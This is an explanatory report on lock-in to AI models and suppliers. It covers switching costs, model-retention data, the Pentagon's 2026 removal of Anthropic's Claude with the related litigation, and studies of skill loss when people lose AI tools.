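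Some utilities now protect other customers with minimum-payment tariffs, which require large users to pay for most of the power they reserve even if they don't use it. In 2025 Ohio's regulator approved a tariff that requires large new data centers to pay for at least 85 percent of the electricity they reserve for up to twelve years. The money covers the lines and equipment the utility builds for them. After Ohio Power introduced the tariff, its list of proposed projects shrank from more than 30 GW to 13 GW, according to BloombergNEF. Many of the missing projects were probably speculative, though some developers may have gone to other states.

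The same kind of tariff could cover a power plant, but twelve years is a small part of the plant's life. Suppose a utility spends $2 billion on a 1 GW plant for one data center and plans to recover $50 million a year over forty years, ignoring interest. If the data center closes after five years, it will have paid $250 million, leaving $1.75 billion to recover. A twelve-year tariff at 85 percent would bring in about $300 million more over the next seven years, leaving about $1.45 billion. The utility could reduce that loss by selling the plant's electricity to someone else, but the plant would keep emitting.

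## Dependence on a particular AI model

A company that rents an AI model from a supplier is tied to that model mainly by the work its staff have done to fit it into the business. Switching models costs money, as closing a power plant early does, and the company can weigh that cost against the benefits of a different model.

### How a user comes to depend on one model

At the hospital that uses AI to draft discharge letters, engineers write instructions for the model, known as a prompt, and adjust them until the drafts are good enough. Many of the adjustments correct the tendencies of one model. If that model often leaves out changes in medication, the engineers will add an instruction to include them, but another model given the same prompt may list every drug twice. The hospital's tests are also tailored to that model, because staff write them to catch errors they have already seen.

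The hospital may also fine-tune the model by training it further on the hospital's own letters. It can reuse those letters with a different model, but it has to pay for the training again and check the result. Some services also keep a memory, such as notes on how each doctor likes letters to read. If the hospital uses the model as an agent, which carries out several steps by itself using other software, engineers have to connect it to the records system and the appointment calendar and decide what it may change in each.

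Other ties have little to do with the technology. The hospital's security and privacy officers approve a particular supplier to handle patient data, and that approval does not cover a rival. A volume contract may give the hospital a discount for spending a minimum amount. Doctors also learn which mistakes to look for in the drafts, and a new model makes different ones.

### When switching pays

The cost of switching is the total of retesting, retuning, reapproval, retraining, the output lost while people adjust, and any money the hospital still owes under a volume contract. Ignoring interest, switching is worthwhile if the yearly gain multiplied by the number of years it lasts is larger than this total.

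The invented figures below compare switching to a rival's model with switching to the same supplier's next model. They assume the hospital produces 144,000 letters a year and an hour of a doctor's time costs $100.

| Cost | Rival's model | Same supplier's next model |
|---|---|---|
| Retesting (doctors grade 500 drafts at 12 minutes each) | $10,000 | $10,000 |
| Retuning prompts and software links | $30,000 | $15,000 |
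| Security and privacy reapproval | $50,000 | – |
| Retraining (600 doctors for half an hour) | $30,000 | – |
| Lost output (extra correction time at first) | $20,000 | $10,000 |
| Total | $140,000 | $35,000 |

The hospital pays five cents a letter for the model, or $7,200 a year. It could save money by switching to an open-weight model, one whose developer publishes the trained parameters so that anyone can copy and run it. Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues (2025) report in *The Emerging Market for Intelligence* that such models cost about 90 percent less than closed models with similar benchmark scores. That would save the hospital $6,480 a year, and the switch would take more than 21 years to pay for itself.

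A better model is a stronger reason to move. If a rival's drafts take 30 seconds less to correct per letter, the hospital saves 1,200 hours of doctors' time a year, worth $120,000, and recovers its switching cost in 14 months. But if the current supplier catches up after six months, the hospital gains only $60,000 and would have done better to wait.

Price matters more to heavy users. A software company that spends $5 million a year on model use would save $4.5 million a year by switching to a model that is 90 percent cheaper, so it would recover even a $1 million switching cost in under three months.

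### Why lock-in to one model may be shallow

Much of the technical work of switching models is now easy. Demirer and colleagues studied OpenRouter, a marketplace where developers can reach hundreds of models through one interface. Developers there can change models with a small edit to the request and name fallbacks in case their first choice fails. Rival models are also close in quality. OpenAI's early models each led the benchmark rankings for about a year, but since 2024 the lead has changed hands often and by small margins.

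Open-weight models also limit a supplier's power because customers can switch to another company offering the same model and keep their prompts and tests. Most closed models are available from a single company, whereas at least ten companies each offered 14 of the open-weight models on OpenRouter in late 2025.

Closed models have nevertheless kept most of the revenue. In one week of April 2026, open-weight models handled 48 percent of the tokens (the word fragments by which suppliers measure use) on OpenRouter but earned 15 percent of the revenue. The figures come from *The Cross-Section of Stock Returns and AI Exposure* (2026), a finance paper that uses OpenRouter's own account records. Demirer and colleagues suggest that benchmarks may miss real differences in quality, or that buyers worry about privacy and support. The hospital example suggests a third reason, that the price of the model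 is a small part of what many users would save or spend by switching.

Using several models would make a user less dependent on any one of them, and more companies now do so. On Azure, Microsoft's cloud service, the share of firms that used only one model in a given month fell from over 75 percent in mid-2023 to just over 50 percent two years later. Most firms with several models still did more than 90 percent of their work on one, a pattern Demirer and colleagues interpret as experimentation. The Azure figures come mainly from OpenAI's models, so even a firm that used several may have depended on one supplier. Among applications on OpenRouter, where a second model is easy to add, only 36 percent used two or more in the latest month of data.

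A company with a second model on trial probably has lower switching costs, because it has already done some of the testing and approval, but it does not yet have a working replacement.

### What users have done

Usage records show fast turnover among models. In December 2025 the ten most popular models on OpenRouter handled about 60 percent of its tokens. The same ten had handled about 30 percent in September and none in February, before their release. The leading model usually stayed on top for only a few months.

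*State of AI* (Aubakirova, Atallah and colleagues, 2025), a study by OpenRouter and its investor, the venture capital firm a16z, examined whether users stayed with a model. The researchers analyzed records of more than 100 trillion tokens, mostly from November 2024 to November 2025. The records included which model each request went to and when, but not what users wrote. The researchers grouped users by the month in which they first tried a model, then counted how many came back in each later month.

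Most groups of new users left quickly, but a few early groups did not. About 40 percent of the people who started using Anthropic's Claude 4 Sonnet in May 2025 were still using it in the fifth month, and the same was true of Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro for people who started in June. The pattern was most extreme for OpenAI's GPT-4o mini, where the group from the launch month stayed and every later group left. Gemini 2.0 Flash and Meta's Llama 4 Maverick never had a group that stayed.

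Aubakirova and colleagues describe a "Glass Slipper" effect, which can occur when a new model is the first that can do a job some users have been waiting to automate. Those users build their software and routines around that model and then have little reason to switch, even when newer models appear. The researchers describe the result as strong lock-in.

The data support a weaker conclusion than lock-in. Even in the groups with the highest retention, about 60 percent of users were no longer active after five months. The people who stayed may simply have liked the model, and the study did not measure whether they wanted to leave. Some users of models from the Chinese company DeepSeek left and later returned, which the study explains as a choice they made after trying the alternatives. Early users may also differ from later ones. People who adopt a new model early are often experienced developers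 with a specific job in mind, and they probably stay longer with any model.

The account records in *The Cross-Section of Stock Returns and AI Exposure* fit that explanation. They cover January 2024 to April 2026 and follow each account for twelve weeks after it first uses a model. Among experienced accounts, 6.9 percent were still active on the model in the twelfth week, compared with 4.4 percent of the others. Closed models were barely better at keeping users than open-weight models, retaining 5.4 percent of their new accounts compared with 4.8 percent. These rates are far below 40 percent partly because they average over all groups and partly because they count activity in a single week instead of a month.

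OpenRouter's data probably understates lock-in among AI users elsewhere. Its customers are mostly app developers and young companies, and the service is designed to make switching easy. A hospital with a slow approval process is unlikely to be among them. Some customers who appear to have dropped a model may actually have settled on it. OpenRouter charges a 5.5 percent fee when customers buy credit, so a heavy user who settles on one model can save money by buying directly from its maker, and would then disappear from the data.

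### From the model to its supplier

Users change models more readily than they change suppliers. When Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025, use of Claude 3.5 Sonnet fell by nearly as much as use of the new model rose, while use of OpenAI's and Google's leading models barely changed. Demirer and colleagues found a similar pattern when Claude 4 Sonnet replaced Claude 3.7 Sonnet, though many users kept the older model. They compared daily use in the 20 days before and after each release, so other events in those weeks could have affected the results.

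The account records show the same difference on a larger scale. On average, only 35 percent of the ten models on which OpenRouter's customers spent the most were still in the top ten twelve weeks later, compared with 80 percent of the ten companies that earned the most. Spending has also become more concentrated among companies. By a standard measure, the market went from the equivalent of five equally large suppliers at the start of 2024 to about three in April 2026, while concentration among individual models hardly changed.

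The table for the hospital shows one reason this might happen. Moving to the same supplier's next model costs a quarter as much as moving to a rival's, because the approval, the contract and much of the doctors' experience carry over. If a supplier releases good models often enough, its customers may never have enough reason to pay more to switch to a rival. The concentration could also arise simply because a few companies make the models people most want to pay for.

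### Whether dependence on AI is easier to undo than dependence on software

Klotz (2026), in *The Buy-or-Build Decision, Revisited*, compares buying business software from a vendor such as SAP or Oracle with building it using AI agents that write code. A company that buys puts its data into the vendor's formats, trains its staff on the vendor's system and shapes its processes around it. A company that builds its own software owns the code and depends on an AI supplier only for the tool that wrote it.

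Klotz argues that the dependence on AI is less binding, mainly because several suppliers offer comparable models and the code stays with the company when it changes supplier. A company that has built its invoicing software with one firm's coding agent can hire another firm's agent to maintain it. The software keeps running in the meantime, whereas a packaged system would stop working if the company stopped paying for it. Klotz also expects packaged software to become harder to leave, as vendors add AI assistants and personalization that work only inside their own products.

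The argument is conceptual, and Klotz says no one has tested it across industries or types of company. It also covers only AI that writes software. The hospital's letters, by contrast, depend on a model every time a doctor presses the button. The model is more like a rented service in this case, and the drafts stop the same day if the supplier cuts off access.

Klotz notes that some dependence remains, because an outside supplier sees the company's source code and business rules and sets the price of every later change. A company can avoid both problems by running an open-weight model on its own machines, but Klotz expects such models to lag behind the best commercial ones. The company would still rely on the model's developer for improvements, though nobody could take back the copy it already has.

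### Platforms, clouds and stored context

Easy switching between models can leave users more dependent on the service that gives them access to those models. A developer who reaches every model through OpenRouter can drop any of them in minutes, but has to redo the connections to leave OpenRouter. Large cloud companies are harder to leave because they also hold their customers' data, security settings and spending commitments. During the period Demirer and colleagues studied, Amazon's and Google's clouds sold Anthropic's models while Azure sold OpenAI's, so a company's earlier choice of cloud affected which models it could easily use. Azure has since added Anthropic's models, which gives its customers more choice but doesn't make Azure easier to leave.

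Agents add a newer kind of dependence. *When Digitalization Transforms Itself* (Schieferdecker, 2026) describes how software agents produce plans, memory files, logs and machine-readable rules as they work, which then feed into later decisions. A coding agent that has worked on a company's software for a year may have notes on why engineers rejected certain designs and which tests fail at random. A new agent without those notes will repeat old mistakes. If the company keeps the notes as ordinary text files on its own computers, another supplier's agent can read them. If they exist only in the first supplier's memory system, they add a switching cost that grows with every month of use.

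There is little direct evidence on how much users lose by switching models. The studies of OpenRouter track requests to models, so they cannot show what a user leaves behind. A customer can limit the loss by choosing early on where the notes are stored, which is much easier than reconstructing them after a year.

### When the supplier ends access

The maker of a gas turbine cannot shut it down once a utility has installed it. An AI supplier can withdraw a model from all its users on the same day, and they then have to replace it whether or not doing so is worth the cost to them. The nearest equivalent for a power plant is a gas supplier that stops deliveries, but the plant can then burn gas from another supplier.

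GPT-4o is the best-known case. When OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, it removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT. Many users protested, some because they treated the older model as a companion, and within days OpenAI brought it back for paying subscribers. In February 2026 OpenAI retired it from ChatGPT despite further protests, saying that only 0.1 percent of users still chose it each day. That figure may understate users' attachment, since those on the free plan could not choose it. Developers could still reach GPT-4o through OpenAI's programming interface at the time, so companies that had built products on it had longer to adapt than people who used it in ChatGPT.

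The protesters' experience shows how little control users have over a closed model, though it was not lock-in in the usual sense because they wanted to keep the model they had. OpenAI has also retired GPT-5.5 from ChatGPT, and users of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 briefly lost access to it in 2026. In a short suspension, users mainly lose output, and they lose much less if they have a tested fallback. When a model is retired, they also have to retest and retune their systems.

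Access can also end for commercial reasons. The code editor Cursor lets programmers choose among models from several companies. In August 2026, after SpaceX bought Cursor, OpenAI announced that it intended to end Cursor's access to its models and proposed 12 November as the date. SpaceX also owns the developer of the rival Grok models. Cursor's users could switch to another company's model in the same editor, so the loss fell mostly on people who had tuned their work to OpenAI's. The proposed date gave users about eleven weeks' notice, compared with two and a half years for owners of hard coal plants in Germany.

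Eleven weeks may be enough for a programmer to switch models, but a hospital whose security review takes six months would have to stop using AI for its letters or rush the review. Governments can also force themselves and their contractors to switch. The largest such switch so far was the Pentagon's removal of Claude in 2026.

Users can also change supplier more cheaply when their model is retired, much as drivers can go electric more cheaply when their car wears out. If the hospital's supplier retires its model, the hospital has to spend $35,000 to move to the successor anyway. Moving to a rival then costs only $105,000 more, which a rival that saves $120,000 a year in doctors' time would repay in less than 11 months. Frequent retirements therefore make it somewhat easier to leave a supplier, though approval and retraining still favor staying.

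### European rules on changing cloud provider

The European Union has tried to lower some switching costs by law. Its Data Act, which has applied since September 2025, gives customers of cloud services the right to move to another provider or to their own machines. A contract may require at most two months' notice. The provider then normally has 30 days to complete the move, or up to seven months if 30 days is technically unfeasible, and the customer has at least another 30 days to retrieve its data. Until January 2027 providers may charge no more for switching than it costs them, and after that they may charge nothing.

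These rules would help the hospital move its records, and probably also the letters and logs its AI service has produced. They matter most to a customer with a lot of data in one cloud, where transfer fees alone could discourage a move. The Act protects a provider's trade secrets, so the hospital probably could not demand a copy of a closed model it had paid to fine-tune. European Commission guidance also allows early-termination penalties in fixed-term contracts, so a volume contract would keep much of its effect.

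The $140,000 in the hospital's example includes no transfer fees. The hospital would still have to test the new model, rewrite its prompts, get a new approval and teach its doctors what to look for. The customer's right to switch also does not oblige a supplier to continue offering a model that the customer wants to keep.

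## The Pentagon's removal of Claude in 2026

Companies usually change AI models when it suits them, so we can learn little from their switches about users who would find leaving hard. In 2026 the leaders of the US Department of Defense (the Pentagon) ordered all of its staff to stop using Anthropic's models, whether or not they wanted to. The department said the removal took seven to eight months, which was longer than the deadline allowed but shorter than one contractor had predicted.

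### The dispute and the order

The Pentagon awarded Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, a $200 million contract in July 2025. The Pentagon later insisted on the right to use Claude for all lawful purposes. Anthropic refused to allow mass surveillance of Americans or fully autonomous weapons, which its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said were contrary to American values. Pentagon officials replied that mass surveillance was already illegal and that internal policy restricted autonomous weapons. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth accused the company of seeking a veto over military operations.

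On 27 February 2026 Hegseth declared Anthropic a supply chain risk, a label officials had previously used against foreign companies such as Huawei. President Trump told all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products at once but gave the Pentagon up to six months to do so, according to CBS News' *Hegseth declares Anthropic a supply chain risk*. Hegseth made the formal determination in early March. Anthropic sued, calling the determination illegal retaliation for protected speech, and the government defended it as a national security measure.

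Kirsten Davies, the Pentagon's chief information officer, gave detailed instructions in a memo dated 6 March, which CBS News' *Internal Pentagon memo orders military commanders to remove Anthropic AI technology* describes. Commanders had 180 days, until 2 September, to remove Anthropic's products from their systems, including systems for nuclear weapons, missile defense and cyber warfare. Contractors had the same deadline for their Pentagon work. They could keep using Claude for other customers, as Amodei pointed out in a statement quoted in The Straits Times' *Pentagon informed Anthropic it is a supply chain risk, official says*.

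Only Davies could grant an exemption, and she would consider one only for mission-critical work that directly supported national security operations and had no viable alternative. The unit also had to submit a plan for reducing the risk. A unit that had never tried a second model therefore had a better case for keeping Claude than one that had prepared a replacement.

### How much work depended on Claude

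Claude was the first AI model approved for the military's classified networks, and in early March it was still the only one running there. In *Top Pentagon official recalls the ‘whoa moment’* (Ma, 2026), Emil Michael, the Pentagon's under secretary for research and engineering, describes how leaders realized how much they relied on it.

Much of this reliance involved Maven, Palantir's software platform that analyzes intelligence and helps the military choose targets. People familiar with Maven said in a Reuters article published by Military Times that many of its prompts and workflows were built with Claude Code, Anthropic's tool for writing software. To replace Claude, Palantir would have to connect another model and rebuild parts of Maven.

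The military was also using Claude in the war with Iran, which began the day after Hegseth's announcement. Claude mainly sifted intelligence reports, found patterns in them and summarized the results. Mark Montgomery, a retired admiral, told CBS News that the military was processing about a thousand potential targets a day, with AI doing analysis that used to take days. Any gap between removing Claude and installing a replacement would have greatly reduced that output.

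Pentagon programmers used Claude Code widely, and staff had built agents on Claude to search large amounts of data. Developers complained to Reuters that they would lose those agents if they switched from Claude.

Some of the resistance came from a preference for Claude itself. One contractor told Reuters that Claude was the best model and that Grok, from Elon Musk's company xAI, often gave inconsistent answers to the same question. This preference is weaker evidence of lock-in than the rebuilding and the new security approvals, which the Pentagon would have had to pay for even if a rival's model were just as good.

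### Forecasts and progress

The order's six months were in effect the department's own forecast of how long the removal would take. Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon Moving to Replace Anthropic Amid AI Feud, Official Says* (2026) reported that Cameron Stanley, the department's chief digital and AI officer, estimated in mid-March that it would take more than a month just to start moving the operations in Iran to another model. Joe Saunders, chief executive of the contractor RunSafe Security, told Reuters that certifying a replacement system could take 12 to 18 months. Counting from the February announcement, certification would have finished between February and August 2027.

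By June the Pentagon was testing models from OpenAI, Google and xAI as replacements on classified systems, according to Tech Times' *The Pentagon Is Racing to Replace Anthropic's Claude* (2026). An official told Reuters that staff had already gone back to querying large datasets by hand in programs such as Microsoft Excel, a task Claude had previously done for them.

The department announced on 15 June that it had moved at least two thirds of its AI workflows, according to Fortune (2026). On 10 September Michael put the share at about 90 percent and promised to finish by the end of that month, as Vincent (2026) reported in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*. In October a spokesperson told MeriTalk that the department had stopped using Anthropic's products (*DOD Halts Use of Anthropic AI*).

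| Date in 2026 | Days after the announcement | Department's account |
|---|---|---|
| 17 March | 18 | More than a month needed to start moving operations in Iran |
| 15 June | 108 | At least two thirds of AI workflows moved |
| 2 September | 187 | Deadline in the memo |
| 10 September | 195 | About 90 percent moved |
| October | 220 to 241 | Use has ended |

The department issued its statement on a Monday in October, so the range in the last row covers the Mondays from October 5 to October 26. The department finished removing Claude between 33 and 54 days after the memo's deadline, and at least four months before Saunders's earliest date.

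Progress seems to have slowed. The department moved two thirds of the work in the first 108 days, even though it probably spent much of that time preparing, but took another 87 days to move roughly another quarter of it. The easiest work probably went first. The two figures may not be directly comparable, because the June figure covers AI workflows in general, while Michael was describing classified systems, and the department did not explain how it counted either.

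Saunders may have been wrong about how long certification takes, or the department may have shortened it. The department both ordered the removal and approves software for its own networks, so it could review the replacements first. A hospital that has to satisfy an outside regulator cannot do that. OpenAI also had a head start, because it announced an agreement to put its models on the classified networks the same day Hegseth declared Anthropic a risk.

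### Whether use has really ended

According to *Problemy Pentagonu z AI*, a summary of a BBC report by the Polish broadcaster TVN24, the department was still using Claude shortly before it announced that it had stopped. Several people familiar with the matter said that staff had used Claude the previous week for research, analysis and gathering intelligence, and that it had supported operations against Iran. One said that staff had used Anthropic's tools, including its Mythos models, throughout the dispute.

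These accounts are hard to reconcile with Michael's claim in September that all the Maven work had moved "months ago". The BBC's sources said Claude was part of Maven and helped identify possible targets and prepare one-page reports for commanders. Lauren Kahn, a former Pentagon official now at Georgetown University, told the BBC that this deep integration had made Claude hard to remove quickly. Michael and the BBC's sources could both be partly right if Palantir had moved the main platform while some users kept Claude for related tasks. Exemptions could also explain use after the deadline, but the department has not said why it finished late.

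On 20 November, a CNBC interviewer asked Michael whether the Pentagon was using Claude at all. He answered that it was not doing so for "war activities", for supply chain activities or for the things Anthropic refuses to do, according to *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026), an account of the interview on the partisan site Freedom Bunker. His answer was less definite than the October statement because it did not rule out other uses.

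Users depend more on a model when no rival can do the same job, and Mythos may be such a model. It is unusually good at finding and patching weaknesses in software, and in May Michael called it "a separate national security moment" that the whole government was handling. Even officials who wanted to be rid of Anthropic apparently treated Mythos differently from a model that OpenAI or Google could replace.

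### The court cases

The legal dispute gave staff who expected a settlement a reason to delay the removal. One federal agency's chief information officer told Reuters that the agency would delay its phase-out, hoping for an agreement before the six months ended. Other officials and contractors were deciding whether to switch permanently to a rival or stay ready to return to Claude quickly. Keeping the old prompts and agents ready costs extra, much as Germany pays to keep some closed coal plants in reserve.

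The government had issued two designations under different laws, and Anthropic had to challenge them in different courts. Judge Rita Lin in California temporarily blocked one designation in the spring. On 8 April the federal appeals court for the D.C. Circuit declined to suspend the other, as Mondaq's *Two Courts, Two Postures* explains. The remaining designation was enough for the government to keep excluding Claude, so the phase-out continued.

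The final rulings followed the same pattern. On 27 August Lin set aside the first designation. She found that the law behind it covers sabotage or subversion by an adversary, not a company enforcing its contract terms in good faith, and that the government had violated Anthropic's right to free speech. On 25 September the D.C. Circuit upheld the second designation, which rested on a different law, by two votes to one. According to National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban*, the majority held that Anthropic had "manipulated" Claude under that law by training it not to perform certain tasks, whatever the company's motive.

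By then, the government had dropped its claim that Anthropic could alter the military's version of Claude after installation. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) notes that the court thought it enough that Anthropic had trained the model and could in theory send updates. Any company that supplies a closed model trains it and can usually update it. Anthropic argued in its petition for a rehearing, summarized in The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*, that the majority had made the law presumptively cover every government contractor. If that is right, the Pentagon could order its new suppliers out in the same way.

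Anthropic filed the petition on 13 October, and the government opposed it on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). A win for Anthropic would remove the remaining ban but would not oblige the Pentagon to buy Claude again or rebuild what it has replaced.

### Compared with closing a coal plant

The Pentagon's removal of Claude took about a quarter as long as the two and a half years' notice that owners of hard coal plants get in Germany. RWE's agreement on lignite allowed more than seven years, and Britain's last coal plant closed nine years after the government announced the end of coal power.

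The Pentagon could replace Claude faster than a grid can replace a large power plant, mainly because the replacements already existed. A grid that loses a large plant needs other plants to supply the same power, and companies can take years to build them. OpenAI, Google and xAI had already trained their models and had the chips to run them, so the Pentagon was waiting for approvals, tests and rewritten software. If no rival model had been available, the Pentagon would have had to choose between keeping Claude and going back to ordinary software such as Excel in the middle of a war.

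The removal looks slower relative to how long the Pentagon had used Claude. According to Anthropic's petition, the department first used Claude in March 2025, but the BBC reported that the government and military had used Anthropic's tools since 2024. The Pentagon had therefore used Claude for about one to two years, and removing it took at least a quarter as long as that. By comparison, two and a half years' notice for closing a coal plant is less than a tenth of the plant's usual life. After only one or two years of use, removing Claude was a large job, though still far smaller than closing a coal plant.

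Germany compensated RWE for closing its lignite plants early, but Anthropic received nothing comparable. In April the D.C. Circuit judges accepted evidence that Anthropic had lost federal contracts and business customers and could lose billions of dollars in revenue. They noted that it could not recover the money as damages even if it won the case.

### What the removal cost and what stayed in place

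The Pentagon has not published the cost of the change or any test comparing the replacements with Claude. The $200 million contract price covers Anthropic's work but not Palantir's rebuilding, the new approvals or the hours that staff lost, so it is not a good estimate of that cost.

Officials disagree about how well the replacements compare with Claude. Michael told reporters that the transition had "been great", that Maven's users liked newer versions of ChatGPT much better than Claude, and that Grok was far faster than both. He had defended the removal from the start, and newer models from any company would probably have compared well with the version of Claude that users had in March. Another official told Vincent that 20 minutes with a personal Claude subscription at home achieved as much as four hours on government systems. The official blamed restrictions on GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's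 unclassified AI platform, where users could not build agents or connect the platform to their email. These limits would have applied to any model.

Few other organizations could have done the same. The Pentagon has an enormous budget, could order its contractors to share the work, and had several large suppliers competing to replace Anthropic. A hospital would have to find the money and staff within its ordinary budget and would have less influence over a software vendor that was slow to rebuild its product. The seven to eight months are therefore a poor estimate for smaller users, who might take longer because they have fewer resources or less time because they have far fewer systems to change.

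The Pentagon kept Palantir's Maven platform, which now runs other companies' models, so it ended its reliance on Claude without reducing its reliance on Palantir. It also promised to stop depending on a single AI provider, which should make the next switch easier.

The Pentagon replaced Claude with other models but kept using AI, and its staff used AI for more of their work at the end of the removal than at the start. GenAI.mil had recently added ChatGPT and Grok, and sailors in Hawaii were taking classes in building agents. One official had told a team to run every piece of work through AI at least once before bringing it in.

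## Dependence on AI in general

The Pentagon could drop Claude because other models took over Claude's work, but if it had given up AI altogether, its staff would have had to do that work themselves. Dependence on AI in general is like a society's reliance on fossil fuels, which can deepen even as the society changes suppliers.

Output usually falls when people lose a useful tool, so a fall alone doesn't show lock-in. Suppose an analyst writes 10 reports a week unaided and 13 with AI. If she loses access and returns to 10, she has lost a benefit but is no worse off than if she had never used AI. If she now manages only 8 because she is out of practice, she is worse off than if she had never used it. Giving up AI is also hard if her employer has promised clients 13 reports a week and dismissed the colleague who could have written the other three.

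### Skills that fade

Some of the best evidence on fading skills comes from colonoscopy, because clinics recorded how well doctors did before they used AI. The doctor looks through a camera for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer, and an AI system can mark suspicious spots on the screen. Clinics judge quality by the adenoma detection rate, the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma.

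Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, reviewed a study of four Polish centers that introduced an AI system for colonoscopy in late 2021. After that, whether a doctor used AI depended on the date of the examination. Budzyń and colleagues, who ran the study, compared only examinations done without AI in the three months before the system was introduced and the three months after. The detection rate fell from 28.4 percent of 795 examinations to 22.4 percent of 648. Each of the 19 doctors had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies, and they averaged 28 years of experience.

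The study was observational, and Zhou points out that it didn't report how long the doctors spent looking, which strongly affects what they find. The patients also changed, but the later group included more men, who tend to have more adenomas, which should have raised the rate. The number of advanced adenomas per examination stayed the same, which suggests that the doctors mostly missed less dangerous growths. In *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in diagnosis, Sánchez (2026) rated the result a "signal", meaning that it rests on a single study or on designs open to other explanations.

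A Norwegian trial tested what happens after doctors stop using AI. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies, first without AI, then with it, then without it again. They measured the share of examinations in which the doctors found a polyp of at least 5 millimeters.

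| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| 6 experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

After adjustment for differences among patients, the inexperienced doctors did about as well after using AI as before it, so their gain did not last. The experienced doctors did slightly worse, but the decline could have been due to chance. The trial was small, and some of the inexperienced doctors did fewer than 30 examinations in the last phase. Still, within its margin of error, the experienced doctors' odds of finding a polyp fell by at most 24 percent, while the odds of finding an adenoma in Poland fell by an estimated 31 percent.

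Both results can be right. The Polish doctors were still using AI on other patients when the researchers measured their unaided work, whereas the Norwegians had stopped. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the Polish effect may disappear once doctors stop using AI. Alternatively, the experienced Norwegians may never have come to rely on a system that did not improve their detection rate. Neither study measured a skill falling and then recovering in the same doctors, so recovery remains a reasonable guess.

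Experiments on other tasks have found losses within minutes. In *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026) gave 354 people a series of fraction problems. Some worked alone, while others had an AI assistant that would give the answer on request. The researchers then removed the assistant without warning and gave everyone the same three problems. Those who had used AI solved 57 percent of them and skipped 20 percent, while those who had worked alone solved 74 percent and skipped 11 percent.

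Part of that gap came from the study's design, which excluded people who had solved too few of the earlier problems. This removed 43 people from the unaided group but only 6 from the AI group, whose weaker members could get answers from the assistant. In a repeat experiment with 667 people who were screened beforehand, the gap shrank. AI users solved 71 percent of the problems and unaided people solved 77 percent, and the difference in skipping was no longer statistically significant. The loss was concentrated in the 61 percent of AI users who said they had mainly asked for answers. They solved 65 percent of the final problems, compared with 76 percent for those who had asked for hints. People chose how to use the assistant, so these two groups may have differed in other ways.

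These sessions lasted about 15 minutes, and nobody's pay depended on getting the answers right. Some participants may simply have been annoyed to lose the assistant. The test came immediately afterwards, so it can't show whether the effect would have lasted a day.

People may also fail to notice that they lack a skill. In *Human-AI Conversational Behaviors Predict Unassisted Task Performance* (2026), participants did better while they had AI but had no reliable advantage in later rounds without it. Those who did best with help tended to do worse alone. After an unaided round, they still rated their own success higher than people who had never had help did.

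Longer exposure may do more lasting damage. Qazinform's *AI tools may weaken professional skills over time, studies suggest* describes accountants who had relied on automated software for more than a decade. When they lost it, many found they had forgotten how to do routine tasks. That software was older and simpler than today's AI, but current AI is too new for a ten-year study.

### When access ended

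Italy's data protection authority blocked ChatGPT on 1 April 2023 over privacy concerns, according to *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (2023). The ban lasted four weeks and affected every user at once, whether or not they wanted to stop.

*Beyond Code* (Bonabi, Bana and colleagues, 2025) compared software developers in Italy with those in France and Portugal, using the public activity of 88,022 people on the code-sharing site GitHub. The data ran from eight weeks before Italy's ChatGPT ban to four weeks after it. During the ban, Italian developers' code output fell by 6.4 percent relative to the others. That average includes developers who had never used ChatGPT. If a third of Italian developers used it, the loss among users was about 19 percent. When access returned, activities such as reviewing other people's code rose by 9.6 percent.

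An earlier study of the same ban, *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (2024), compared only the four days before the ban with the four days after and found no significant overall effect. Less experienced developers even produced more and better work without ChatGPT, whereas Bonabi and colleagues found that beginners gained the most output from having it. They argue that four days is too short, because software takes weeks to plan, write and review. Developers could also get around the ban, and GitHub Copilot, an AI tool made for programmers, stayed available. Workarounds and Copilot would both make the measured effect smaller than the effect of losing AI altogether, though Bonabi and colleagues' checks suggest that workarounds made little difference to their own result.

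The Italian figures mostly measure the benefit developers lost during the ban, rather than a decline in their own skills. They compare the ban with weeks when developers already had ChatGPT, which was only about four months old when the ban began, so few developers had had time to forget much. Bonabi and colleagues also found that developers took up fewer new programming languages during the ban. AI had apparently been widening their skills, although using a new language with an assistant's help is not the same as knowing it.

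Losing access to AI also exposes habits that output figures don't show. In the diary study *Oops! ChatGPT is Temporarily Unavailable!* (2026), knowledge workers went without such tools for four days and recorded the gaps this left in their work. Eric Poon, chief health information officer at Duke Health, has seen something similar in hospitals: "When the AI is not there, everybody is uncomfortable" (Tanner, *Will AI make doctors better—or make them less skilled?*, 2026). This discomfort makes AI harder to give up, but only a little if people still know what to do without it.

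### Junior staff who never learn

The physician Rachael Bedard argues in The Straits Times' *AI made me a better doctor. It may be making doctors-in-training worse* (2026) that people can often regain a skill they have stopped practising, but not one they never learned. She uses AI constantly and thinks it improves her work because she had already mastered the job, but she worries about students who have AI from the start.

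A trial at the AI company Anthropic supports her worry. According to Qazinform, 52 software engineers completed a coding task, half of them with an AI assistant. On a quiz afterwards, the AI users averaged 50 percent and the others 67 percent. The AI users had the most trouble with questions about finding errors, the skill a person needs most when checking an AI's code.

Evidence from colonoscopy goes the other way. Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025) reported in *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* that trainees who learned with AI later performed better colonoscopies, though the study included only six doctors. The inexperienced doctors in Norway were no worse after using AI. The design of the tools may explain the difference. A colonoscopy system points out a spot and leaves the doctor to judge it, much as a teacher would, whereas an assistant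 that writes the code leaves the learner little to do.

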